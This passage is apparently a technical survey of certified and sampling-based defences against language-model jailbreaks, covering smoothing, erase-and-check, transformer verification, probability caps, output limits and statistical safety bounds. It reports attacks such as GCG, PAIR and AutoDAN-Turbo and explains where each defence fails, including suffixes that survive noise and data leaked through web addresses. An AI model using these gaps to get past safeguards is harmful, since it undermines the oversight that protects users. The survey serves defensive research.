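Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how often attacks on Llama-2 and Vicuna still worked as more characters changed. The success rate fell along a curve and levelled off above zero, where the k-unstable condition requires a sudden drop to zero. They therefore call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if the attack still works with probability at most ε once the noise has changed at least k of its characters. This gives

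α ≥ (1 − ε) × (probability that at least k suffix characters change).

The values of k and ε come from measurements. For GCG on Llama-2, with single characters replaced at random, the success rate after i changes was roughly

0.292 × e^(−0.376i) + 0.013.

If a developer tolerates ε = 0.05, the smallest suitable k is 6. For a prompt of 240 characters with a 100-character suffix and 10% noise, α is then at least 0.93. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies for a 95% chance of stopping the attack, but by their formula two are enough, and ten give over 99.99%. They also derive a tighter bound, which uses the measured curve to include the chance that the attack fails when fewer than k characters change.

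The result depends heavily on the fitted curve. When the noise replaced one continuous stretch of text instead of scattered characters, the curve levelled off at about 0.043. The same tolerance would then require k = 28, but 10% noise changes only 24 characters of the prompt, so the certificate doesn't apply.

The measured success rate is also an average over many attacks, while the binomial formula needs the value of α for the particular prompt. Suppose 7% of suffixes survive any noise and the other 93% never do. One noisy copy then stops 93% of attacks, and adding more copies doesn't help, because the same 7% get through every time. The formula's 99.99% holds only if every suffix has the same chance of surviving. An attacker who finds a suffix that survives can also keep using it.

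Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume attackers don't adapt to the defence, and they tested only models with 7 billion parameters. They say developers would have to fit a new curve for each model and attack. PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off higher, so PAIR needs a larger k or ε.

### Repairing the noisy copies

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair step to SmoothLLM. The defense first disrupts random characters or words in each copy of the prompt. It then rewrites the copy in one of seven ways, such as correcting the spelling, paraphrasing or summarising, so that the model reads normal text. The model answers the rewritten copies, and a majority vote decides whether to refuse. The rewriting methods come from *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*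 (2024), which uses them without disrupting the text first.

The table shows results for Vicuna. AutoDAN-Turbo is an attack that combines several jailbreak strategies. The last column shows accuracy on a test of how well the model follows ordinary instructions.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
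| Disrupt and rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

The repair step made the model safer and more useful than SmoothLLM did. When PAIR could adapt to the defence, its success rate rose only from 20% to 22%. But AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded at least 31% of the time on three of the four models tested.

The theorem behind the method says that the defence works with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N)).

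With ten copies, the theorem requires α to be at least 0.89 for a 95% chance of success, while the exact binomial formula requires only about 0.70. More importantly, the theorem takes α as given and doesn't show that it is high enough for any particular attack, so it provides no guarantee against an attack that usually survives the rewriting.

Lin, Niu and colleagues then assume that α rises with the share q of disrupted text, so that α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq. They call L a Lipschitz constant, although that term means a maximum rate of change and L is a minimum here. If α starts at zero and must reach 0.89 with 10% disruption, each additional 1% of disrupted text must raise the chance of refusal by about nine percentage points. A smooth response to noise would therefore weaken this guarantee, as it does SmoothLLM's. Lin, Niu and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that rewriting increases L because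 it changes the prompt further. A rewrite could also restore the attack.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, assume instead that the attacker only adds tokens and leaves the harmful request unchanged. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that classifies text as harmful or safe. To guard against suffixes of up to d tokens, it runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

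If the attacker added d tokens or fewer, one of the versions is exactly the original request. The software therefore blocks the attack whenever the filter would have flagged that request on its own. By the theorem, the detection rate for a set of harmful requests under attack is at least the filter's detection rate on the same requests without an attack.

The proof doesn't assume smoothness. It holds whatever the filter answers on the other versions, and however well the suffix withstands changes. The method also needs few checks for suffixes, because it works backwards from the prompt it receives. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 21 checks cover all 10¹⁰⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens.

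The guarantee covers only requests that the filter detects. Kumar and colleagues tested two filters. Llama 2, instructed to act as a filter, detected 92% of 520 requests from AdvBench. DistilBERT, a small classifier that they trained on 400 of these requests, detected all of the other 120. These are also the certified detection rates for any value of d. A reworded request counts as a new one, so the filter must detect it separately.

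Blocking a prompt if the filter flags any version of it makes the certificate strong but increases false alarms. If the filter had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each version of a harmless prompt, checking 21 versions would block 19% of harmless prompts. In practice the errors overlap, and both filters passed at least 97% of harmless prompts when guarding against suffixes. Kumar and colleagues had trained DistilBERT to treat shortened versions of harmless prompts as safe.

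Some false alarms are unavoidable if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. Removing one word from "How do I make a bath bomb?" leaves "How do I make a bomb?", so if the filter flags the second question, erase-and-check also blocks the first.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker can put the added tokens. In the table, the prompt has n = 100 tokens, including the added ones, and the attacker adds up to d = 20 tokens, or up to 20 per block.

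| Added tokens | Growth in checks | Checks in this example |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | nd | About 1,800 |
| In two blocks anywhere | (nd)² | Up to 4 million |
| Scattered anywhere | nᵈ | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

DistilBERT took 28 seconds per prompt to guard against six scattered tokens, even on prompts of about 14 tokens. Kumar and colleagues also tested a faster version that checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It detected more than 90% of GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens, but it has no certificate.

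### Fluent jailbreaks

A role-play scenario written in ordinary language fits neither assumption. It may have no suffix to remove, and swapping a few letters doesn't change its meaning. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested the defences in that case. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, and tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Their audit produced 13,800 records across all the defences it covered. The table shows how often the jailbreaks succeeded.

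| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.3% | 15.2% | 13.2% |

SmoothLLM gave no consistent protection. The improvement on Granite was not statistically significant. The deterioration on Phi-4 was significant (p ≈ 0.03), but Pratap and colleagues made 30 such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, so one result like this could easily arise by chance.

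They suggest that the noise disturbed the cues that Phi-4 relies on to refuse. Voting alone could also explain the increase. If a jailbreak works 70% of the time and the noise doesn't affect it, it succeeds on a majority of ten copies about 85% of the time. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations because it compares the vote with a single undefended answer.

Rewriting the prompts without adding noise did not help either, and the average success rate rose to 16%. The audit did not test disrupt-and-rectify, which uses the same kinds of rewriting.

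For erase-and-check, the average success rate was 13.16% whether the software erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. At the 50% setting, it removed 198 tokens on average. For every prompt, the shortened versions were either all safe or all unsafe. Pratap and colleagues conclude that the harmful content was spread through the whole prompt, so erasing tokens could not expose a plain harmful request. The theorem covers only requests with a limited number of added tokens, so this result doesn't contradict it.

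Some of the erase-and-check figures are hard to explain, however. The published procedure can only block prompts, so it can't make a failing jailbreak succeed. Yet the success rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11%. The audit's results also include 91 successful jailbreaks among the records in which every version was unsafe, although the published rule blocks a prompt if the filter flags even one version. The audit's implementation may differ from the original, or the figures may reflect random variation between runs and errors by the automated judge. If chance alone can produce an 11-point rise, the 14-point rise on Phi-4 is weaker evidence of harm.

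Even with no defence, four of the six models refused every prompt, so only Granite and Phi-4 could show an improvement. The prompts were also not designed to defeat these defences, and an attacker who knew which defence was in use could probably do better.

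## Which guarantees hold for every prompt without smoothness?

Erase-and-check gives a guarantee without assuming smoothness, and so do methods that check every text on a finite list, cap the probability of an answer whatever the prompt, or restrict what the model's output can do.

### Checking every text on a list

Running the model on every variant of a text soon becomes infeasible, even if an attacker can only swap in similar words. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) lets an attacker replace each word of a film review with any of up to eight similar words, which gives the median review 10³¹ variants.

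Giving similar words the same vector ensures that swapping them doesn't change the model's output, but it can also merge words with very different meanings. If one word is similar to a second, and the second to a third, all three must share a vector, even if the first and third are not similar. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary would share one vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

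They used interval bound propagation instead. For each word, this method finds the lowest and highest value each coordinate takes across the vectors of the allowed replacements. It then computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each number in the network.

Suppose an attacker may replace the word "fine" in a review with "good" or "great". Each word's vector has two coordinates, a and b. The network computes u = 2a − b and v = b − a, sets either one to zero if it is negative, and rates the review as positive if u − 3v is above zero.

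| Word | a | b | u | v | Score u − 3v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| good | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| great | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Interval | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 1.8 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 1.8 |

u is smallest when a is smallest and b is largest, which gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4. The largest possible v is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The score is therefore at least 0.4 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.1, so no allowed replacement can change the rating. The true minimum is 0.8. The bound is lower because the intervals also include the point (0.5, 0.6), which is not the vector of any word.

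A longer review adds more intervals, but one pass through the network still covers every combination of replacements. The proof doesn't need a Lipschitz constant. It holds even when the replacements are far apart in embedding space, although the intervals are then wide and give weak bounds.

Jia and colleagues also trained networks to keep the bounds tight by penalising the largest error that the intervals allow. The table shows results for a convolutional network on film reviews. The middle column shows the share of reviews that the network still classified correctly after an automated search for harmful replacements.

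| Training | Correct after the search | Certified for all variants |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly reworded examples | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

After training with interval bounds, the certificate covered nearly every review that withstood the search. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the search took over three hours.

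### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Intervals don't record which numbers vary together. If u lies between 0 and 1, then u − u is always 0, but subtracting the intervals gives a range from −1 to 1. Each layer adds errors of this kind and passes them on to the next. When *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) applied interval bounds to BERT, the bounds were too loose to give any result.

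Zonotopes track some of these relationships. They represent each number as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns that range from −1 to 1. If u is 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is one of the unknowns, then u − u is exactly 0. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) explains that a linear layer turns one zonotope exactly into another, which is not true of interval boxes. Attention still causes errors because it multiplies uncertain queries by uncertain keys.

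Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed the first verifier for transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. It bounds each number the model computes between two linear functions of the input, which also preserves some of the relationships between those numbers. They tested it on small classifiers of Yelp reviews by moving one word's embedding. They also tried every word in the vocabulary at that position to find the nearest one that changed the classifier's answer. The table shows average straight-line distances for ten reviews.

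| Layers | Certified by intervals | Certified by linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The distance to the nearest harmful word barely changes with the number of layers, but the linear bounds cover 48% of that distance with one layer and only 7% with three. So when an attacker can change only one word, trying every word in the vocabulary is feasible and more informative than the bounds. The bounds become necessary when many words can change at once.

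In *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) used zonotopes to certify transformers on long texts in which an attacker could replace every word with any of its synonyms. Trying all the combinations would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. They also report certified distances 28 times larger on average than those of the best earlier method. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) consider zonotopes faster than Shi and colleagues' linear bounds but no better at verifying. The two papers may have compared zonotopes with different versions of the linear method, which has a slower, tighter form and a faster, looser one.

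More recent work tightens the linear bounds on products of queries and keys. Huang and colleagues adjust these bounds for each text, which increased the average certified distance for a three-layer Yelp classifier from 0.130 to 0.142. One check took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 before. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) applies a similar idea to classifiers with up to six layers and to TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. For six-layer classifiers, its method certified distances up to 3.6 times as large as Shi and colleagues' method did.

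These models are still far smaller than chat models, which have dozens of layers. Huang and colleagues stopped at three layers because of limits in current techniques and their hardware. Shi and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation to make verification easier, and Liu and colleagues did the same in their standard classifiers. All these tests concern a single classification, but for a chat model that always picks the most likely token, a verifier would have to repeat the proof for every token of the reply.

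Most of this work covers only substitutions. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) notes that only one earlier verifier also handles insertions and deletions, and that it works only on recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read.

### Contexts of any length

For some recurrent models, interval bounds can cover texts of any length. Suppose a model multiplies a stored number by 0.9 at each token, then adds a number between −0.1 and 0.1. If the stored number starts between −1 and 1, it stays in that range for any number of tokens, because after each step its absolute value is at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1.

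*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) extends this argument to several layers of state-space models, a family of recurrent networks that includes Mamba. One of its certificates covers a document preceded by any number of copies of a passage, even if an attacker makes different small changes to each copy. Another covers every possible context made from a given set of tokens, but in the paper's tests it was informative mainly when the set contained a single token. The method doesn't apply to ordinary transformers, which keep a separate record of every earlier token instead of a fixed-size summary.

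### The hardness of exact verification

Better software can tighten these bounds, but computing the exact worst case is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for every network unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proved that the problem is NP-hard even for one attention head with two tokens, if their vectors can vary within boxes. Once the attention scores can change by a constant amount, even approximating the worst case well is hard. These results concern the hardest cases, so a particular model may be easier to verify.

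Discreteness makes the problem easier for a single attention head. Ataei shows that when each token comes from a finite list, the exact worst case is efficient to compute. A head's output, measured along one direction, is a weighted average Σ e^(sⱼ)vⱼ / Σ e^(sⱼ), where sⱼ is the attention score of token j and vⱼ its value. It exceeds a threshold r exactly when

Σ e^(sⱼ)(vⱼ − r) > 0.

For a given query, each term depends only on the token at its own position, so one can pick the worst token at every position separately. With 100 positions and nine options for each, this takes about 8,000 evaluations per threshold, although there are about 3 × 10⁹⁵ possible texts.

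The shortcut fails in the next layer, where the vector at each position depends on many tokens, so the choices are no longer independent. Ataei tested certificates on every head of GPT-2 small, using continuous changes to each head's input vectors. The certificates were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than standard linear bounds, but each one covers only one head.

### Proofs based on an explanation of the model

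Understanding how a network works can shorten a proof about it. Gross and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers to output the largest of several numbers and tried to prove lower bounds on their accuracy in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. If the input is four numbers from 0 to 63, a complete check covers 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million.

A compact proof replaces this check with a verifier program that receives the model's weights and an explanation of how they work. For example, if the explanation is that attention to a number rises with its size, whatever the other numbers are, the verifier could compare just the 4,096 pairs of numbers and use worst-case bounds for everything the explanation leaves out. A wrong explanation lowers the accuracy that the verifier can prove, but the proof is still valid.

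Gross and colleagues found that better explanations of a model led to proofs that needed less computation. The main obstacle was the parts of the weights that follow no known pattern. The proof has to allow for the small errors from these parts all pushing in the worst direction, so the errors add up. The models had no feed-forward layers or layer normalisation. Gross and colleagues suggest that larger models may require estimates of typical errors instead of worst-case bounds.

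*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method mainly as a way to judge explanations, and cites Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as later work that uses it. A compact proof bounds average accuracy, so a proved accuracy of 99.9% on 17 million inputs would still allow about 17,000 errors.

### Capping the probability of an answer

Another approach limits the answers instead of listing the prompts. In *Shh, Don't Say That!*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who wants to use a chatbot built for a narrow purpose, such as answering health questions, for something else. Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model that is trained only on text about the permitted subject and is not given the user's prompt.

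Let L(y|x) be the probability that the main model gives answer y to prompt x, and G(y) the probability that the guide writes y on its own. The system works as follows:

1. The main model draws an answer y, which has N tokens.
2. The software accepts y if L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y), where the developer chooses k.
3. If the software rejects y, the main model draws again. After T rejections, the system declines to answer.

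On a single draw, the system returns a particular answer y with probability L(y|x) if y passes the test, and never if it fails. An answer that passes has L(y|x) no larger than 2^(kN) × G(y), so this limit holds in both cases. Up to T draws can raise the probability by at most a factor of T, which gives

P(system answers y to prompt x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The right-hand side does not depend on the prompt, so the bound is the same for every prompt, including future jailbreaks. The proof does not compare prompts, so it needs no distance between them. The bound holds however sharply the main model's probabilities change when a token changes, because the software rejects any answer whose probability is too far above the guide's.

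For example, with k = 2, a single draw and an answer of ten tokens, 2^(kN) is about a million. If the guide gives each token of an off-topic answer a probability of 0.01, then G(y) is 10⁻²⁰ and the system produces that answer with probability at most about 10⁻¹⁴. If a jailbreak makes the main model certain to write that answer, the software always rejects it. An on-topic answer to which the main model gives 0.1 per token and the guide 0.05 passes, because the ratio of the two probabilities is 2 per token and the limit is 4.

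The proof requires the main model to sample answers with the probabilities used in the test. If the software always picks the most likely token, the real probability of its answer is 1, and the test would have to use 1.

### What the cap costs

A smaller k tightens the bound but rejects more valid answers. Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. They set k so that the system rejected 10% of on-topic texts. The bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the off-topic texts in all three tests.

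In the medical test, the main model was Llama-3-8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. Keeping the probability of every off-topic answer in the test set below 10⁻⁵ required rejecting about 15% of valid answers. The table shows scores on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark. A question counts toward the score only if the model answered it correctly and the software accepted the reference answer.

| Largest cap on any off-topic test answer | Score |
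|---|---|
| No certificate | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

A cap of 10⁻⁵ is fairly weak against a persistent attacker. Someone sending ten requests per second could still get a particular forbidden answer about once every three hours.

The cap also applies to each exact answer separately, and the same harmful instructions can be worded in a vast number of ways. If there were 10¹² wordings, each with a cap of 10⁻¹⁰, the caps would add up to 100, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Adding the caps for all harmful answers of length N gives T × 2^(kN) times the guide's total probability of writing any of them. With k = 2 and 100 tokens, that total probability would have to be below about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ for the sum to be a useful limit, and no practical number of samples from the guide could confirm this. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list all forbidden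 answers, so they use the largest cap in a finite test set as an approximation.

Staying on topic also doesn't make an answer safe. The guide might assign a dangerous dose the same probability as a correct one, and Emde and colleagues expect that it often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. Because the guide ignores the prompt, it may also accept "Once a year" when a user asks a tax chatbot how often to shower. Using the guide alone would be safer, but it is much less capable than the main model.

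### Limits outside the model

Developers can also restrict what happens to the model's output. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold for every prompt as long as the software works correctly and the model cannot bypass it. These limits guarantee a property of the action or finished product, but a harmful result can also have that property.

| Limit | What it can guarantee | Harmful result that obeys the rule |
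|---|---|---|
| Output grammar | Every completed output is a payment order for at most $100 | A payment of $99 to a thief |
| Permissions | The assistant emails only people in the address book | A confidential file sent to the wrong colleague |
| Machine-checked proof | A banking program never changes the total held in all accounts | A program that moves one customer's money to another |

An output grammar is a set of rules for which strings are valid. Before the model draws each token, software sets the probability of every token that would break the rules to zero and rescales the rest. Suppose a malicious prompt raises the probability of the command "delete" to 0.97 and leaves 0.02 for "read" and 0.01 for "list". If the grammar allows only "read" and "list", their probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3, and "delete" cannot appear. The attacker can still influence which permitted command the model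 picks. If the grammar includes a free-text field, a jailbreak can make the model write anything there.

Permissions are enforced by a separate program, which checks each request the model makes to use a tool or read data and refuses any that isn't on a list of allowed actions. Checking actions one at a time is not enough, because harmless actions can combine into a harmful one. For example, an assistant that may read salary records and open web pages could leak the salaries by putting them in a web address. A stricter rule could block all web access once the assistant has read confidential data, but this would also stop legitimate work, such as looking up a tax rate for the payroll.

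With machine-checked proofs, the model writes a program together with a proof that the program meets a formal specification. A small checker, such as the one in Lean, accepts the program only if every step of the proof is valid, so the guarantee holds even if the model is unreliable or malicious. However, the proof covers only what the specification requires. If a sorting program only has to return a list in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input rules this out, but the program could still take years to finish or copy the data elsewhere unless the specification or the system that runs it prevents that.

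A developer can judge whether such a limit is sufficient by assuming that an attacker controls the model completely and asking what the worst permitted action would be. If losing $100 is acceptable and the software also limits the number of payments, it doesn't matter how easily a single token changes the model's decision. This approach works for harms that a program can recognise from a precise rule. No such rule separates dangerous instructions from harmless chemistry lessons, so a chatbot that writes free text needs a classifier to tell them apart. An attacker can then look for wordings that the classifier gets wrong.

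## What can be guaranteed by sampling?

A developer can measure how often a model gives dangerous answers even when no precise rule separates them from harmless ones. Random testing supports a mathematical guarantee that doesn't require smoothness, because the proof depends on how the developer draws the samples, not on how the model works. The guarantee applies only to the distribution the samples came from.

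### Three thousand harmless answers

Suppose each answer is harmful with an unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n answers are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 0.1%, 3,000 answers would all be harmless only about 5% of the time. A developer who finds no harm in 3,000 answers can therefore rule out any larger p at 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

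p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound for zero failures. With one harmful answer in 3,000, the limit rises to about 0.16%. Showing that harm is rarer than one in a million takes about three million clean samples.

The 95% describes the test rather than the model: if the model's true failure rate were above the limit, it would pass the test less than 5% of the time. A developer who tests many versions and reports only the one that passes loses this protection. If 20 unsafe versions each independently have a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

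Labelling errors weaken the bound too. If a judge misses one in five harmful answers, a 0.1% bound on the rate of harm it detects becomes a 0.125% bound on the true rate.

### One prompt or many

Sampling 3,000 answers to one prompt lets us put an upper bound on the rate of harmful answers to that prompt, but not to any other. Sampling 3,000 prompts, with one answer to each, lets us bound the average rate over the distribution of prompts. An average of 0.1% could mean that every prompt carries a 0.1% risk, or that one prompt in 1,000 always produces a harmful answer. A test with one answer per prompt can't distinguish these cases, and in the second case an attacker who finds such a prompt can get a harmful answer every time.

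### Searching the tree of possible answers

When a test finds no harm, Clopper-Pearson gives a lower limit of zero, so it can't show that a model is unsafe. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute a better lower limit for a single prompt. They treat the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds one token. The probability of a partial answer is the product of its token probabilities, which the model supplies exactly. Their search works as follows:

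1. The software picks the most promising partial answer, favouring those that are likely and whose hidden states resemble those of harmful answers.
2. It runs the model once and adds the 10 or 20 most likely next tokens, each as a new branch.
3. If a classifier marks a new partial answer as harmful, the software adds that answer's probability to the lower bound and stops extending it.
4. When half the computing budget is gone, the software completes the most promising branches with their most likely tokens.

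Suppose the search finds two harmful partial answers with probabilities 0.0002 and 0.0001, and neither is the beginning of the other. No complete answer can start with both, so the model produces harm with probability at least 0.0003. Unexplored branches can only add to this. The hidden states affect how quickly the search finds harm, but a misleading signal from them can't make the bound false. The proof requires that a harmful partial answer stays harmful whatever follows it.

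The table shows results at temperature 1 with 20 branches per step. Each method could generate about 1,000 tokens in total, and the sampling intervals have 95% confidence.

| Model and request | Interval from sampling | Lower bound from search |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosive ingredients for lawful use | 0 to 28% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama-3.2-3B, bomb ingredients | 0 to 5.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Wi-Fi hacking tools | 0 to 9.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
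| Llama-3.2-3B, ways to rob a bank | 0 to 11.9% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama-3.1-8B, bomb ingredients | 0 to 6.8% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ways to rob a bank | 0.06 to 13.1% | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wi-Fi hacking tools | 2.7 to 23.5% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The search proved that harm was possible in five cases where sampling found none. On Phi-4, it found an unlikely token after which the model named forbidden ingredients. But the search's lower bound can be loose. In the last two rows, where harm was common enough for sampling to find, sampling gave a far higher one. Most of these tests defined harm by a list of forbidden words, so an answer that named a hacking tool only to warn against it would count as harmful.

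A lower bound on harm cannot certify that a prompt is safe, so Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, also track the probability of answers not yet explored. If the software has confirmed that 90% of the probability leads to harmless answers and 3% to harmful ones, the chance of harm lies between 3% and 10%. BEAVER always extends the most likely unfinished answer, which they prove takes the least computation to resolve every answer above a chosen probability.

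BEAVER was tested on five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using requests wrapped in adversarial instructions. On 300 prompts designed to elicit toxic text, it proved that Qwen3-4B stays non-toxic at least 90% of the time on 142 prompts and falls short of that on 54, leaving 104 undecided. BEAVER also proved that Gemma-3-12B falls short on 47 of 50 prompts, while the method of Nazeri and colleagues proved this for 20 with the same budget per prompt.

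The answers in that test had at most 32 tokens, and longer ones have far more branches. Refusals are hard to certify because a model can phrase them in many ways, each too unlikely for the search to reach. When the reasoning of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking ended in a decision to refuse, BEAVER certified the answer that followed as safe in only 1 of 301 cases. Even a successful certificate allows a 10% probability of harm. In the most thorough runs on Qwen3-4B, an average of 15–18% of the probability was still unresolved, so BEAVER is far from being able to certify a limit of 0.1%.

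### Certificates over distributions of prompts

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies Clopper-Pearson confidence intervals to distributions of prompts. Its method, LLMCert-B, takes prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, puts the same random prefix in front of each, and checks whether the answers show bias. The prefixes are random tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks, or jailbreaks with noise added to their embeddings. With the first two kinds of prefix, the method needs only the model's answers, so it also works on closed models. Adding noise to embeddings requires more access than closed models give.

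On prompts about professions, GPT-4 gave unbiased answers 99.9% of the time after an unmodified jailbreak. When LLMCert-B mixed that jailbreak with others, the lower and upper bounds on GPT-4's chance of giving an unbiased answer averaged 80% and 96%. For Mistral-7B they averaged 22% and 42%. Each certificate used 50 samples, so the lower bound could be only about 93% even if every answer was unbiased. The bias detector matched human judgement in 76% of cases. Chaudhary and colleagues state that the certificates describe average behaviour over the chosen prefixes, not behaviour on the worst prefix.

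*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the successor to this work, introduces a programming language for describing prompt distributions. A developer describes the scenarios as a graph, and the language draws independent prompts from it. With 95% confidence, Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email addresses under adversarial prompts from one such program.

BEAVER can also be used to assess each sampled prompt. Its bounds for each prompt are certain, so the only statistical step is generalizing from the 300 prompts to the whole distribution. For each of the five models, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in a privacy test had more than a 10% chance of producing a leaked address. This method is better at proving risk than safety, because it counts undecided prompts as not risky. For Qwen3-4B on toxic text, the interval for the share of prompts proved risky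 was 14–23%, but up to 53% of the sampled prompts could have been risky.

### Choosing a threshold from data

Conformal risk control uses samples to adjust a system instead of only measuring it. Suppose a model gives each answer a confidence score and declines to answer below some threshold. The developer collects n labelled examples and chooses the lowest threshold at which

(number of wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

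where α is the permitted error rate. With 999 examples and α = 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine wrong answers. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next answer is wrong. The proof needs the next example to be exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of the examples is equally likely. It also needs errors never to increase as the threshold rises. The guarantee is an average over possible sets of examples, so one unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low.

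*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes other versions that divide an answer into separate claims and remove those that seem unreliable. None of these methods can make a weak model useful without withholding some of its answers. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that if a model is wrong 10% of the time and the target error rate is 1%, any method that assumes nothing about the distribution must decline at least 9% of inputs.

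The same paper moved thresholds from one dataset to another when the model's error rate was above the target. The standard method missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. In *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), conformal risk control exceeded a 5% error limit in all ten runs on an adversarial stream of school math problems.

An overall limit can also hide failures in a small but critical group. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets separate limits for different parts of a model's tool calls, such as the target of an action and any credentials. With thresholds fixed in advance, this method met the limits in all eight tests with new attacks or models. A single overall threshold met them 42.5 percentage points less often. In these tests, the method with separate limits stopped every attack but intervened unnecessarily in 30.6% of cases.

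### Estimating harm that is too rare to see

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to estimate probabilities so small that ordinary sampling would almost always estimate them as zero. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, drew each input token independently, and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice. The true probabilities, which they measured using about 4 billion random inputs, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model 65,536 times.

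Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution, each rare output it produces counts as 1/1,000. Activation extrapolation instead splits each of the model's final hidden vectors into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts across samples as if they were independent, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4 billion artificial ones.

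Both methods beat ordinary sampling. Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two, but it has to find inputs that cause the output. If a model misbehaved only after a secret password, importance sampling would estimate a probability of zero unless it found the password. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it doesn't depend on finding such inputs.

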